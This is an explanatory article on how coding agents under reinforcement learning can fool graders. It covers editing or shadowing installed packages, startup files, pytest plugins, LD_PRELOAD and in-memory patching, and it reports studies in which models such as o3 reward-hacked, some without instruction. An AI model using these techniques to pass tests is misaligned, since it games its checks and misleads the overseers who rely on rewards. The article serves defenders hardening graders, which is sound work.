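# Tampering with installed dependencies by the agent being graded, and the integrity of pinned packages

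## Why a grader can be fooled through the packages it imports

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through a command line, where it reads and edits files, runs programs and eventually submits a result. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, attempts a task many times, and each attempt, from first action to submission, is a *rollout*. A program called the *grader*, or the verifier in many papers, inspects the work from each rollout and assigns a reward.

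The grader for a programming task usually runs tests, which depend on third-party packages. These packages supply the test runner, which finds and executes the tests, and comparison functions, such as an assertion helper or a numerical closeness test, which decide whether an output matches the expected one. The packages are ordinary files on disk, often in the same container as the agent. An agent that can change those files can make wrong work pass without editing the tests.

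This kind of tampering is a form of reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high reward without doing the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of training environments built from whole code repositories, lists better-known forms, such as deleting tests, special-casing the test inputs and exiting early with a success status. A reviewer who reads the submitted patch might spot those. But installed packages are normally outside the project's source tree, so the patch doesn't show changes to them.

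### From image build to reward

Builders of these environments usually take a bug report and its merged fix from a public repository, then check out the project as it stood before the fix. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes a pipeline of this sort. The pipeline splits the merged change into a fix patch and a test patch, and builds a container environment around the unfixed project. Such an environment is based on a container image, a frozen file system from which a tool such as Docker can start any number of identical, isolated containers. The environment also includes an evaluation script, whose pass or fail result becomes the reward. The pipeline requires the script to fail on the unfixed project and pass once the fix is applied.

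Packages are installed during the build. A package is a bundle of modules published under a name and a version number, and Python's installer unpacks each one into a directory called site-packages. A lockfile in the project may record the exact version of every package to install, usually with a hash. Some projects also contain vendored libraries, which are third-party code that the maintainers copied into their own source tree and that no installer manages. By the end of the build, the builder has tested the evaluation script with one particular set of these files, so its behavior with any other set is untested.

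For each rollout, the training system starts a container from the image and gives the agent the bug report and a shell. The agent edits the project, runs the tests it can see and, if the network is open, installs packages. In the shell, the project and the test runner are both just files. When the agent submits, the grader runs the hidden tests and converts the result to a number, usually 1 or 0.

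Graders often undo some of the agent's changes before running anything. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real GitHub issues, resets every file named in the upstream test patch but leaves other files that the agent created. *Maco-RL* (2026) likewise isolated and restored protected test files. Restoring the tests is worth doing, but if they then run in the container where the agent worked, they use whatever packages it left in site-packages.

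### How Python decides which file to load

A test file gives only the names of the modules it needs, so the interpreter has to find them. According to the Python documentation's *The import system*, it first checks a table of modules already loaded in the current process and stops if the name is there. Otherwise it tries the modules built into the interpreter, then searches a list of directories called `sys.path` in order, stopping at the first match. The Python documentation's *The initialization of the sys.path module search path* says the list starts with the directory of the running script (or the current directory), followed by any directories in the `PYTHONPATH` environment variable, the standard library, and finally site-packages.

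A file with the same name as an installed package loads in its place if the file comes earlier on Python's module search path. Programmers call this shadowing, and beginners do it by accident when they name a script after the library they want to use. *Modules*, in the Python documentation, describes it as an error unless the programmer intended the replacement.

By default, the test runner pytest inserts the directory that holds each test file at the front of `sys.path`, as the pytest documentation's *pytest import mechanisms and sys.path/PYTHONPATH* explains. Tests can then import a project's local copy of a package, even though the same tests would run against the installed copy under a different import mode. The pytest documentation recommends a directory layout that avoids this confusion.

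Python loads a module once per process, and every later import of the same name returns the same module object. Code that runs earlier in that process can therefore alter a comparison function in memory without changing the file on disk. Python also caches a compiled copy of each module and by default runs that copy instead of the source file if the copy's recorded timestamp and size match the source, according to the Python documentation.

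### 41 where the test expects 42

Suppose the task is to repair a function `answer()` that should return 42, and the agent's version returns 41. The hidden test is short:

```python
from checks import assert_equal
from project import answer

def test_answer():
    assert_equal(answer(), 42)
```

With the genuine `checks` package, the helper compares 41 with 42 and raises an error. The runner catches the error and records a failure, and the grader assigns 0.

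Now suppose the agent has altered the installed `checks` package so that `assert_equal` returns without raising an error, whatever its arguments. The test calls `answer()`, gets 41, and passes it to `assert_equal`. No error is raised, so the test function finishes, the runner records a pass, and the grader assigns 1. The function still returns the wrong value, and the test file is identical to the one the builder wrote.

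This works because a test runner records a pass when no error is raised, without positive evidence that the value is right. Deleting an assertion helper makes the import fail, and the test with it, but changing the helper so that it never raises an error lets the test pass. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, saw an attacking model disable an assertion helper this way in NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python.

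Python's `-O` option can have a similar effect without changing any file. It removes `assert` statements, according to the Python documentation, so a helper that relies on a bare `assert` stops checking anything. This is a reason to treat the interpreter's settings as part of the problem, along with the package files.

### The reward depends on the library state

The general form of the example is

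r = G(s, T, L)

where r is the reward, G the grader, s the submission, T the tests and L the library state. L covers everything that decides which code runs when the tests import something: the installed packages, their compiled copies, the search path and the interpreter itself. Write L₀ for the state in which the builder validated the environment.

If the agent cannot write to the installed packages L, training increases the expected value of G(s, T, L₀), and the agent can raise it only by submitting code s that the tests T accept. If the agent can write to L, each rollout produces both s and L, and training increases the expected value of G(s, T, L) over both. The best achievable reward is at least as high as before, because the agent can always leave L unchanged. For many graders, there is also an altered state L* that makes G(s, T, L*) = 1 for every s, including the function that returns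 41. Finding L* may take less skill than fixing the bug, and it may also carry over between tasks, because thousands of environments can share one test runner while each has its own bug.

Zeng and colleagues divide an environment differently, into the instruction, the agent's runtime, the verifier and an output specification, which lists the paths copied out for grading (the *output list*). They count a verifier as hackable if an agent can reach the target reward without satisfying the instruction. Their scheme has no separate category for the library state. In a shared container, the library state is part of both the runtime, which the agent is supposed to change, and the verifier, which it isn't supposed to change.

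### What training does with a tampered pass

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the best known of a common family of training methods that sample several rollouts of the same task and compare them. Each rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In a group of eight with one honest pass, two tampered passes and five failures, the rewards add up to 3, so the mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and each of the three passes has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625. Some versions then divide by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but still treats all three passes alike. The last column below gives the advantages under a grader immune to tampering, where only the honest pass has a reward of 1 and the mean is 0.125.

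| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with an immune grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 honest pass | 1 | +0.625 | +0.875 |
| 2 tampered passes | 1 | +0.625 | −0.125 |
| 5 failures | 0 | −0.375 | −0.125 |

Two thirds of the positive advantage in this group goes to tampering. The honest pass is reinforced less than it should be, and the penalty on honest failures triples. The problem is worse on hard tasks, where if seven rollouts fail and the eighth tampers, the eighth gets an advantage of +0.875, the same as a lone genuine solution would have. Once all eight tamper, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing more from the task even though the training curve shows a 100% pass rate.

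The training update doesn't take into account how a rollout got its reward. *Coding or Cheating?* says of reward hacking in general that training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates its intent, just as it would reinforce a real solution. In the Qwen Team's experiments in *The Verification Horizon*, a model trained without behaviour monitoring passed with the help of a flagged shortcut in 28.57% of rollouts, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench. The figure was 0.56% when a monitor penalised such rollouts during training. The monitor mainly looked for agents fetching the published fix, so these results support the general mechanism but don't measure the rate of package tampering.

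The same team found "evaluation-harness tampering", which includes changes to dependency pins, test configuration, timeouts and test selection, in 8.25% of rollouts. In an environment the team had already hardened, those rollouts passed 41.47% of the time, against an average of 59.99%. The team takes such results as a sign that the hardening reduced the benefit of tampering. It may have, but the comparison pools all tasks, and an agent could well edit the test configuration mainly on tasks where it is stuck. Training compares a rollout only with other attempts at the same task, so a rollout that tampers its way to a pass on a task that honest attempts fail still gets a large positive advantage.

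### The threat model

How much of the code a grader imports can be changed by the agent depends first on which files the agent can write to. In the least restricted environments, it can write to every file in the container. Restricting it to the project directory protects less than it seems to, because that directory contains the vendored libraries and test configuration files, and Python can search directories inside the project before site-packages.

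Whether the agent can tamper with packages also depends on whether it runs as root, the administrator account. Docker containers run as root unless someone configures another user. A root agent can undo ordinary file permissions, so making site-packages read-only through permission bits alone doesn't stop it. An agent without root can still rewrite anything its account owns, which often includes the Python environment because the builder installed it under that account.

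A program that the agent leaves running in the background can alter the packages after the grader has checked them. If the grader first kills every leftover process, the packages are less likely to change after the check.

The last condition, and probably the most important, is whether the grader shares the agent's container. The alternative is a *fresh grading container*, started from the original image, which receives only the files on the output list. Zeng and colleagues measured the difference on 102 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench. They told Claude Opus 5 to cheat and described eight publicly known attacks to it. Seven of the attacks replace or interfere with programs the tests depend on, such as the interpreter, the shell or the installed test runner, and the other uses a background process to swap the grader's script. Claude Opus 5 earned the reward without doing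 the task in 5.2% of attempts on environments that the team had hardened with separate grading containers, and in 82.0% of attempts on environments hardened by the same procedure without separation.

Even with separation, attackers who could read the grader's source code succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, compared with 92.8% without it. SWE-bench shows one reason why. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the SWE-bench evaluator applies the agent's patch in a container, runs the tests there and relies on the output. The installed packages may be genuine when the evaluation starts, but the submitted code then runs in the same container.

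Unless the builder has arranged otherwise, the safe assumption is that the agent is root, can write anywhere in its container, may leave processes running, and will have its work graded in that same container. This threat model assumes that the agent can't break out of the container or rewrite the stored image. An agent that could do either would also defeat the protection of grading in a fresh container.

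### Package changes that honest work needs

Many rollouts change packages for legitimate reasons. A fix may need a newer version of a library, the environment may lack something the project requires, or the task itself may be to install software. Banning all changes would therefore fail correct work, and treating every changed file as cheating would wrongly flag many rollouts.

Changes to dependencies differ in how they affect the verdict. Installing the real library that a project needs lets the tests exercise the project, whereas putting an empty stand-in under the library's name lets them pass without exercising anything. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports on agents that were supposed to get a repository running, and includes a case in which the tests passed only because the agent had created a replacement. Such an agent collects the same reward whether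 or not it meant to deceive.

Some package changes are cheating of another sort. In a case from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a coding model, an agent working on a bug in pytest installed a specific pytest release and inspected its source, in search of a published fix. That is a leak. A patch copied this way can be correct, so G(s, T, L₀) = 1 and the work passes with the original packages in place. Checks on package integrity won't catch it. (The install could matter in a second way here, because pytest is also the test runner, and a shared container would keep the new version.)

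An obvious test for tampering, then, is to grade the submission again with L₀ restored. If it still passes, the reward didn't depend on the altered packages, but a failure is ambiguous because an honest submission that needs a newer library would also fail. Keeping the grader's packages separate from the submission's would remove most of this ambiguity. That is often possible for a test runner but harder for NumPy. The attack on NumPy's assertion helper came in a task about Astropy, an astronomy library that depends on NumPy, so the submission needed the same package that the grader used to compare results.

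## Where packages can be altered, and the cases on record

To secure a grader, the builder first has to list everything the grader loads and work out who can write to each item. A pytest run that imports NumPy loads several hundred modules, most of them imported by other packages rather than by the test file itself.

### Listing what the grader loads

The builder should make the list by running the grader's exact command in a clean container with a known good solution in place, because code submitted by an agent could falsify any record made inside its own process.

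Import tracing is the easiest place to start. With the environment variable `PYTHONVERBOSE` set to 1, Python prints each module it loads and the file it came from. Setting the variable is safer than changing the command to `python -v -m pytest`, because `-m` adds the current directory to the search path, which may change which files load. With the value 2, Python also prints every path it tried before finding the module. The paths where it found nothing belong on the list too, since a file placed at one of them would load instead of the genuine module.

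A dump of the loaded modules at the end of the run is shorter and easier to compare between runs:

```python
import sys

for name, module in sorted(sys.modules.items()):
    spec = getattr(module, "__spec__", None)
    print(name, getattr(spec, "origin", None), getattr(spec, "cached", None))
```

Each line of the dump gives a module's name, the file it came from and the path of its compiled copy. The dump covers only one process and omits configuration files and libraries that aren't Python modules.

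A trace of opened files fills most of those gaps. On Linux, `strace -f -e trace=%file` records every system call that takes a file name, made by the test runner or any program it starts. The trace shows configuration files, shared libraries and failed lookups. The output is long, the run is much slower, and some container setups block tracing.

These three methods show what the grader reads. The builder can see what the agent wrote by comparing the container's file system with the image. `docker diff` lists the paths that a container has added, changed or deleted since it started, though it leaves out mounted volumes. Zeng and colleagues make a similar comparison to draw up the output list. They run the reference solution in a throwaway container, compare the result with the untouched image, and filter out changes to dependencies as noise. Filtering out those changes makes sense for finding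 the solution's files, but an inventory has to include them.

Finally, the builder checks write access from the agent's own account. Checking a file's permissions isn't enough, because on Linux a user who can write to a directory can usually delete a file in it and put another in its place, even if root owns the original.

The table below is a shortened example. The agent's ordinary account owns the project in `/app` and a Python environment in `/opt/venv`, and root owns everything else.

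| What the run loads | Where it is | Which method shows it | Can the agent write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and base interpreter | `/bin/sh`, `/usr/local/bin/python3` | file trace | no |
| Standard library | `/usr/local/lib/python3.12/` | import trace | no |
| System C libraries | `/usr/lib/` | file trace | no |
| pytest launcher | `/opt/venv/bin/pytest` | file trace | yes |
| Startup files | `site-packages/*.pth` | file trace | yes |
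| Test runner's code | `site-packages/_pytest/` | module dump | yes |
| Plugin registrations | `site-packages/*.dist-info/entry_points.txt` | file trace | yes |
| NumPy's compiled modules | `site-packages/numpy/_core/*.so` | module dump | yes |
| Compiled copies of modules | `__pycache__/` in each package | file trace | yes |
| pytest settings | `/app/pyproject.toml` | file trace | yes |
| Shared test setup | `/app/tests/conftest.py` | module dump | yes |
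| Environment variables | `PYTHONPATH`, `LD_PRELOAD` and others | a printout from the grader | depends on how the grader starts |

If the agent ran as root, every "no" in the table would become a "yes". Even without root, the agent can rewrite the test runner. Making root the owner of `/opt/venv` would change six rows.

### Edited files and files placed in front of them

The simplest kind of tampering is editing an installed source file, as with the altered `assert_equal` in the earlier example. Such an edit is easy to detect from outside because the file's digest, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, no longer matches that of the copy in the image. A legitimate upgrade also changes digests, but it normally changes the recorded version number too, so altered files are more suspicious when the version number is unchanged. Even then, they don't prove cheating, because a stuck programmer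 or coding agent may add a print statement to a library and forget to remove it.

Shadowing leaves the genuine package untouched, so comparing site-packages with the image shows no difference. The module dump, however, lists a different origin for the package. For example, `numpy` might come from `/app/numpy/` when the clean run loaded it from site-packages. Comparing origins between the two runs detects this, except where the project under test is supposed to supply that package, as in a task about NumPy itself.

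The clearest case on record comes from Java, which looks for classes along a *classpath* much as Python looks for modules along `sys.path`. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) present a benchmark of long programming tasks and describe how they attacked their own graders during development. In a task on Arquillian, a Java testing project, the attack planted a class named `JUnitCore`, which is also the name of the class that runs tests in JUnit, a widely used Java test framework. The planted class reported every test as passing, and the grader accepted the step. The team fixed this by putting the scorer's own test runner first on the classpath, so that Java finds the genuine class before the agent's.

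Grading in a separate container wouldn't have been enough by itself. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* run in one, but on a copy of the agent's workspace, which would include any class planted there. The reordering also protects only what the scorer puts first, so a helper library further down the classpath would need the same treatment. None of the evaluated models came up with this attack, so the case shows that it works but isn't evidence of how often agents would use it.

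### Files that load without an import

Some files run even though no test mentions them. When Python starts, the standard `site` module reads every file in site-packages whose name ends in `.pth` and executes any line that begins with `import`. It then tries to import two optional modules, `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize`. Code in any of these places runs in every Python process that uses the environment. It runs before the test runner does, so it could replace a comparison function before any test uses it.

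A new or changed startup file, or an unfamiliar module near the top of the import trace, is a sign of tampering. Banning `.pth` files outright would break legitimate packages that install them, as well as projects that developers install with pip in editable mode. Python's isolated mode, `-I`, gives only partial protection because it ignores `PYTHONPATH` and the user's personal package directory but still processes the `.pth` files in site-packages.

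Pytest also imports plugins automatically at startup. Any installed package can register one through an entry in its metadata, without any setting in the project. A plugin can change a test's outcome after the test has run, so the report can record a pass even when a genuine comparison function correctly raised its error. A builder who checks only the assertion libraries would miss this.

With the option `--trace-config`, pytest prints its active plugins, which the builder can compare with the list from a clean run. A hostile plugin could alter that printout, though, so it's better to read the package metadata from outside the container. Setting `PYTEST_DISABLE_PLUGIN_AUTOLOAD` stops registered plugins from loading automatically, so the grader has to name any that the project needs. The setting doesn't affect `conftest.py`, a file of shared test setup that pytest loads from the project. *Do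 Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* points out that a `conftest.py` added by the agent at the top of the repository survives SWE-bench's reset.

### Compiled code

Python checks a module's compiled copy only against the timestamp and size of the source file, so an altered copy can run, and reading or hashing the source won't reveal it. Git seldom reveals it either, because most projects have Git ignore the cache directories. New compiled files in a file-system diff are weak evidence of tampering, since Python also writes them during runs without tampering when it first imports a module.

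The practical response is to delete every `__pycache__` directory before grading, so that Python recompiles from source the builder has already checked. The cleanup should also look for compiled files outside those directories, because Python can load a compiled module that has no source file.

Shared libraries are harder to inspect. NumPy and PyTorch do most of their arithmetic in compiled code, and a change there could make two different arrays compare as equal even if every Python file is unchanged. The module dump lists the compiled modules that Python imports directly, but not the libraries that those modules load. Those libraries appear in the file trace and in the process's memory map, which Linux exposes under `/proc`.

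The environment variable `LD_PRELOAD` tells the Linux loader to load an extra library into each dynamically linked program before its normal ones. Zeng and colleagues gave their attackers eight known attacks, one of which uses an injected library to write a passing reward before the grader's process begins its ordinary work. An injected library could also interfere with a hashing tool that the builder runs inside the container to look for changed files. The builder can avoid this problem by stopping the container and hashing its file system from outside.

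### The programs that run the tests

An attacker who can replace the interpreter or the test runner doesn't need to alter any package. Other attacks on the list from Zeng and colleagues replace the Python launcher with a wrapper that detects calls to pytest and reports success without running any tests. The launcher's digest reveals the replacement, and the output may too if it shows fewer tests than the builder expects. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* check the test count and give no reward when a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares.

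Many graders fetch their test runner, such as pytest, only after the agent has finished. This can be trusted to restore the original library state L₀ only if the agent has not tampered with the download tools or installers. Two of the listed attacks target this step. One intercepts the download and supplies a modified runner, and the other intercepts the package installation and swaps in a launcher that reports made-up results.

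A genuine package manager can still give the grader false information. In task 1219 of SETA, a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, the agent must set up a virtual display so that browser tests can take screenshots at three resolutions. Zeng and colleagues report that an agent instructed to cheat built and installed empty Debian packages with the names of the required display driver and utilities. `apt`, the system's package manager, then reported that the requirements were present. Attackers also got past the grader by starting a dummy process that looked like a display server, and by replacing the program that lists screen resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines.

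Checking the installed files against the package manager's records would not have exposed the empty packages, because the agent made both and they match. The builder would need to compare the packages with the distribution's archives or, better, test whether the display works. Even if the empty packages were blocked, the agent could still use the dummy process and the fake program.

### Changes that exist only in memory

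A submission can also alter an already loaded library in memory. Unlike the changes described so far, this leaves no file or environment variable that someone could find.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI testing organization METR, describes an evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The main program carries on before the GPU has finished, so to time a kernel, the grader has to call a synchronization function that waits for the result. When the grader imported o3's submission, the submission disabled that function, so the grader's clock stopped without waiting for the GPU.

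To score well, the submission had to be correct as well as fast. It searched the grader's running code for the reference answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned that almost instantly. In a programming-contest task from the same report, o3 replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always returned a perfect score.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU programs. Its grader measured speed with a timer from Python's standard library, and any code in the same process can replace that timer. If the replacement always returns zero, the measured speedup is infinite. The team suggests either checking the timer's integrity or moving the measurement into a process that the agent can't modify. Moving the measurement is safer, because code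 that can replace the timer can probably replace the integrity check too.

A perfect match between the installed files and the image rules out tampering on disk, but it doesn't show that the grader used the code in those files.

### The Terminal Wrench audit

The tricks in SETA task 1219 come from the largest public audit of this kind, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026). *Terminal Wrench* took 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks and added an instruction to each to look for ways past the grader without solving the task as intended. The attacking models in the released data were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and none of them could read the grader's source.

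In the audit's first stage, more than 40,000 attempts produced at least one apparent hack on each of 395 tasks. The team then attacked those tasks more persistently in a second stage of 6,289 attempts, and the published counts of cheating come from that stage. Hacks succeeded in 58% of these attempts, but this isn't an estimate for benchmark tasks in general because the team had selected tasks that looked vulnerable.

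An agent told to cheat may still pass by solving the task honestly, so the team used a language model as a judge to classify each attempt as a serious exploit, non-serious hack, legitimate solution or no reward. Of the 4,848 attempts that passed the grader, the judge labelled 3,632 as hacks and 1,216 as legitimate, so counting every pass as cheating would have overstated the number of hacks by a third. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,027 legitimate solutions and 1,119 hacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 38 legitimate solutions and 1,495 hacks.

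The researchers then checked by hand the first 49 environments in which the judge had found a hack, and they agreed with the judge on all of them. These 49 weren't a random sample, and even a random sample of that size with no disagreements would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence. The check also couldn't reveal hacks that the judge had missed.

Three papers describe this audit. All of them give 3,632 hacks, but they disagree about how many environments are hackable:

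| Account | Tasks | Hackable environments | Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 1,860 | 331 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1,968 | 323 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 | 409 | 47 of 89 |

The two task totals differ because some benchmarks share tasks, and removing the 108 duplicates from 1,968 leaves 1,860. The rise to 409 hackable environments (22%) comes entirely from the Terminal-Bench family, where the count went from 85 to 171. Zhong and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both count 238 in SETA. It is unclear why the Terminal-Bench count doubled. Anyone who quotes the 53% for Terminal-Bench 2.0 should mention that the other two accounts put it at about 15%.

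These figures are probably too low for current models. Zeng and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks in their original, unhardened form. They told it to cheat but gave it no hints and did not show it the grader's source code. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.3% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the audit had also used as an attacker, succeeded on 37.3% of the same tasks.

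Bercovich and colleagues assigned each of the 3,632 hacks to one or more categories, but the share that edited an installed package can't be worked out from them. The closest category is "binary-hijacking", with 428 cases (12%), which counts replaced programs, altered standard-library modules and altered system tools together. The empty packages in task 1219 might well fall under "hollow-implementation", which has 2,243 cases and covers work that passes the tests but contains no real logic.

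### Tampering that nobody asked for

Every hack in the audit followed an instruction to cheat. The audit was meant to find out whether a task can be hacked, and it doesn't measure how often an agent would cheat without being told to. The 2,352 honest runs that *Terminal Wrench* includes for comparison don't measure this either. As *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) explains, these are runs in which an agent without the cheating instruction solved the task legitimately. Runs in which such an agent cheated are excluded by design.

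METR's reviewers found that o3, without being told to cheat, engaged in reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (30.4% of runs, according to Zhong and colleagues). On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, but also mentions task difficulty and the different software around the model as possible reasons. On the one task where METR tried asking o3 not to cheat, with 20 runs for each wording, the request made almost no difference.

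These rates include every kind of reward hacking, and METR warns that they may be significant underestimates. Hacks are hard to detect partly because reviewers rely on what agents write about their plans. Bercovich and colleagues tested a language-model monitor set to wrongly flag 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of hacks with access to the agent's reasoning, but only 44% with just the commands and their output.

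Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce such behavior. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained two small Qwen 3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and failed to get reward hacking from training alone. One possible reason is that a model has to stumble on an exploit before training can reinforce it, and small models may seldom do so.

For a model in the middle of training, the best available figures are still those in *The Verification Horizon*, where 8.25% of rollouts tampered with the evaluation harness and 41.47% of those passed. They come from an automated review of a model called Qwen-Turbo on its training tasks, and the paper mentions no instruction to cheat. Multiplying the two gives the share of all rollouts that both tampered and passed:

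0.0825 × 0.4147 ≈ 0.034

That is 3.4% of all rollouts, or about 5.7% of the passing ones, since 59.99% passed overall. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.113 between tampering and passing, but this follows from the same three numbers, so it isn't independent evidence.

Even the 3.4% figure is an uncertain measure of how often tampering won a reward. Some of those rollouts may have passed because the fix was good, some of the flagged changes may have been harmless, and the reviewer may have missed some tampering. The paper's own example shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change is harmless. An agent working on qutebrowser, a web browser, planned a marker that would skip certain tests on versions of a graphics library that lacked a feature. Such a marker can hide a failure, but developers also use it legitimately, and the paper notes that reviewers have to distinguish the two.

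The category also groups changes to dependency pins with edits to continuous-integration files and retry settings, among other changes. Edits to tests or their expected outputs have a separate category, found in 3.69% of rollouts. Neither category counts changes to files in site-packages separately.

There appears to be no published count of edits to installed packages alone, whether or not the agent was prompted to cheat. The available figures combine them with other kinds of tampering. Builders can get this count for their own environments by saving a file-system diff of the Python environment with each rollout's reward, then comparing pass rates within the same task between rollouts that changed an installed package and those that didn't.

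## Pinning packages by hash and checking the installed copies

Builders who want a grader to use genuine packages often start with hash pins. A hash pin is a digest in a lockfile that a downloaded package archive must match before the installer unpacks it. Hash pins are useful while the builder is creating the image, but they don't protect the installed files from an agent, because the installer checks only the archive. Detecting changes to the installed files requires a separate check with its own list of digests.

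### How pip checks a download

By default pip, Python's standard installer, does nothing to protect against remote tampering and may run arbitrary code from the packages it installs, as PyPA's *Secure installs* warns. (PyPA is the Python Packaging Authority, the group that maintains pip.) Protection comes from an optional hash-checking mode, in which the builder lists digests in a requirements file:

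```
checks==1.4.0 \
    --hash=sha256:7d1f...
difftext==0.9.2 \
    --hash=sha256:b302...
```

Here `checks` is the assertion package from the earlier example, `difftext` is an invented package it depends on, and the digests are shortened. A hash on any line turns on hash checking for every package in the installation.

In this mode, pip first rejects any requirement that it can't tie to a fixed archive. Each package needs either an exact version (`==`) or a direct link to a file. Git repositories and local directories fail because there is no single file to hash. According to a comment in PyPA's source code, the exact-version rule "isn't a security check". It spares users a surprising hash mismatch when a new version comes out.

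Next, pip downloads the archive to a temporary directory, computes its digest and compares it with the listed ones. One match is enough, so a line can hold several digests for a package whose archives differ by platform. If none matches, pip stops with an error.

The rule also covers packages the builder never asked for by name. If `checks` needs `difftext` and the file has no digest for it, pip reports an error, since an attacker could otherwise get bad code in through the one unhashed package. The digests must use SHA-256 or something stronger, except that, for legacy reasons, pip also accepts an MD5 digest embedded in a requirement's URL. MD5 is broken, so it's worth searching a requirements file for `#md5=`.

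Package indexes such as PyPI, the main public index for Python, supply a digest with each download link. pip checks this digest to catch corrupted downloads but doesn't count it towards the requirement for a hash. Anyone who can replace the archive on the server, or redirect the download to another server, can also supply a matching digest. A digest that the builder recorded earlier and stored in a local lockfile doesn't have this weakness, as long as the agent can't edit the lockfile.

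*Secure installs* also suggests collecting the digests by running pip with `--require-hashes`, because pip then shows the digest of each package it fetched. This is convenient, but the digest describes whatever the server sent. If the archive was already bad, later installs will accept the same bad archive because it matches the pinned hash.

For the installation itself, *Use “pip install” safely* recommends this command:

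```
python -m pip install --require-hashes --no-deps \
    --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

The first option makes pip fail if someone commits a requirements file without hashes. `--no-deps` stops pip from looking for further dependencies, because the file should already list all of them. It also means pip no longer reports an error when the file omits a dependency, so the omission shows up later as a failed import. Running `pip check` after installation finds such omissions. It checks only declared dependencies, not the contents of files.

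The last option restricts pip to *wheels*, archives that pip installs by unpacking them and moving the files into place. A source distribution may run its own code during the build. The hash pin covers the source archive, but the files in site-packages also depend on the compiler and build tools. The builder has to relax the option for packages that publish no wheel.

The project under repair is normally a local directory, which hash-checking mode doesn't accept. Version 26.2 of pip added the option `--no-require-hashes`, which PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) says stops pip from automatically requiring hashes for every package. pip then checks only the packages listed with hashes and installs everything else unchecked, including dependencies that the requirements file omits. It is safer to install the hashed packages first and then add the project with `pip install --no-deps .`, which keeps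 strict mode on for everything else. Building the project may still download build tools, and since version 26.2 an ordinary constraints file no longer controls their versions, so an environment builder needs `--build-constraint` to control them.

Locally built wheels are another special case. When pip builds a wheel from a source distribution, it caches the wheel, and since version 23.1 it has used that cache in hash-checking mode too. Each cache entry contains an `origin.json` file with the digest of the source archive, which pip compares with the hash pin. If they differ, pip ignores the cached wheel and downloads the source again. If they match, pip installs the wheel without hashing it because, according to its source code, the wheel isn't the original archive. pip would therefore accept an altered wheel if its `origin.json` were intact, which matters if a grader reinstalls packages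 from a cache that the agent could write to.

### What a hash pin proves

A successful check proves that the archive had the recorded digest when pip installed it. For a cached wheel, it proves only that the cache entry contains the right digest for the source. PyPA's *Repeatable Installs* lists the threats that hash-checking addresses, all of which concern what arrives over the network: a compromise of PyPI or of the certificates that secure the connection, and an archive that changes without a new version number.

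Once pip has unpacked the archive, nothing links the installed files to the archive's digest, and the builder can't recompute that digest from site-packages. According to PyPA's *Binary distribution format*, an installer moves files to their destinations, rewrites the first line of some scripts to point to the right interpreter, updates the package's list of files and compiles the modules. The installed tree therefore differs from the archive even when nobody has tampered with it.

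Running the same pinned installation again just before the tests will not, by default, repair an altered package whose version number still fits the requirement. Suppose the agent has altered `assert_equal` in the installed `checks` package, whose metadata still gives the version as 1.4.0. PyPA's *pip install* explains that pip leaves an installed version as it is by default. The resolver, the part of pip that chooses versions, accepts the installed copy if its version number fits. PyPA's published resolver code uses the digests only to select archives from the index.

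pip then logs that it is "trusting this package without checking its hash" and recommends installing into an empty virtual environment. But this is a debug message, which pip hides by default. The ordinary output reports that the requirement is already satisfied, and the command ends successfully. The grader goes on to run the tests with the altered helper, and 41 passes for 42.

The version number alone offers no protection, because it comes from metadata in site-packages that the agent may also be able to edit. A fake package with the right name and version would satisfy the hash pin, as would the altered one, much as empty Debian packages satisfied `apt` in the SETA task.

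`--upgrade` doesn't help, because it lets pip consider other versions, and the hash pin allows only one. PyPA's *Options that control the installation process* describes how `--force-reinstall` makes pip remove the installed copy and install it again even if the version is the same. To reinstall it, pip fetches an archive and checks it. Whether the result can be trusted depends on whether the agent had access to pip or its cache.

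### The RECORD file

Python packages do come with digests of individual files. Each installed package has a metadata directory whose name ends in `.dist-info`, and in it there is usually a file called `RECORD`. The format, set out in PyPA's *Recording installed projects*, is a table with one line per installed file, giving the path, the digest and the size in bytes. For `checks` it might look like this:

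```
checks/__init__.py,sha256=Qm9v...,2310
checks/__pycache__/__init__.cpython-312.pyc,,
checks-1.4.0.dist-info/METADATA,sha256=x81c...,1184
checks-1.4.0.dist-info/RECORD,,
```

A short script can hash each listed file and compare the result. This catches a careless edit to `checks/__init__.py` and needs no preparation, so it's a reasonable first check of a suspicious container.
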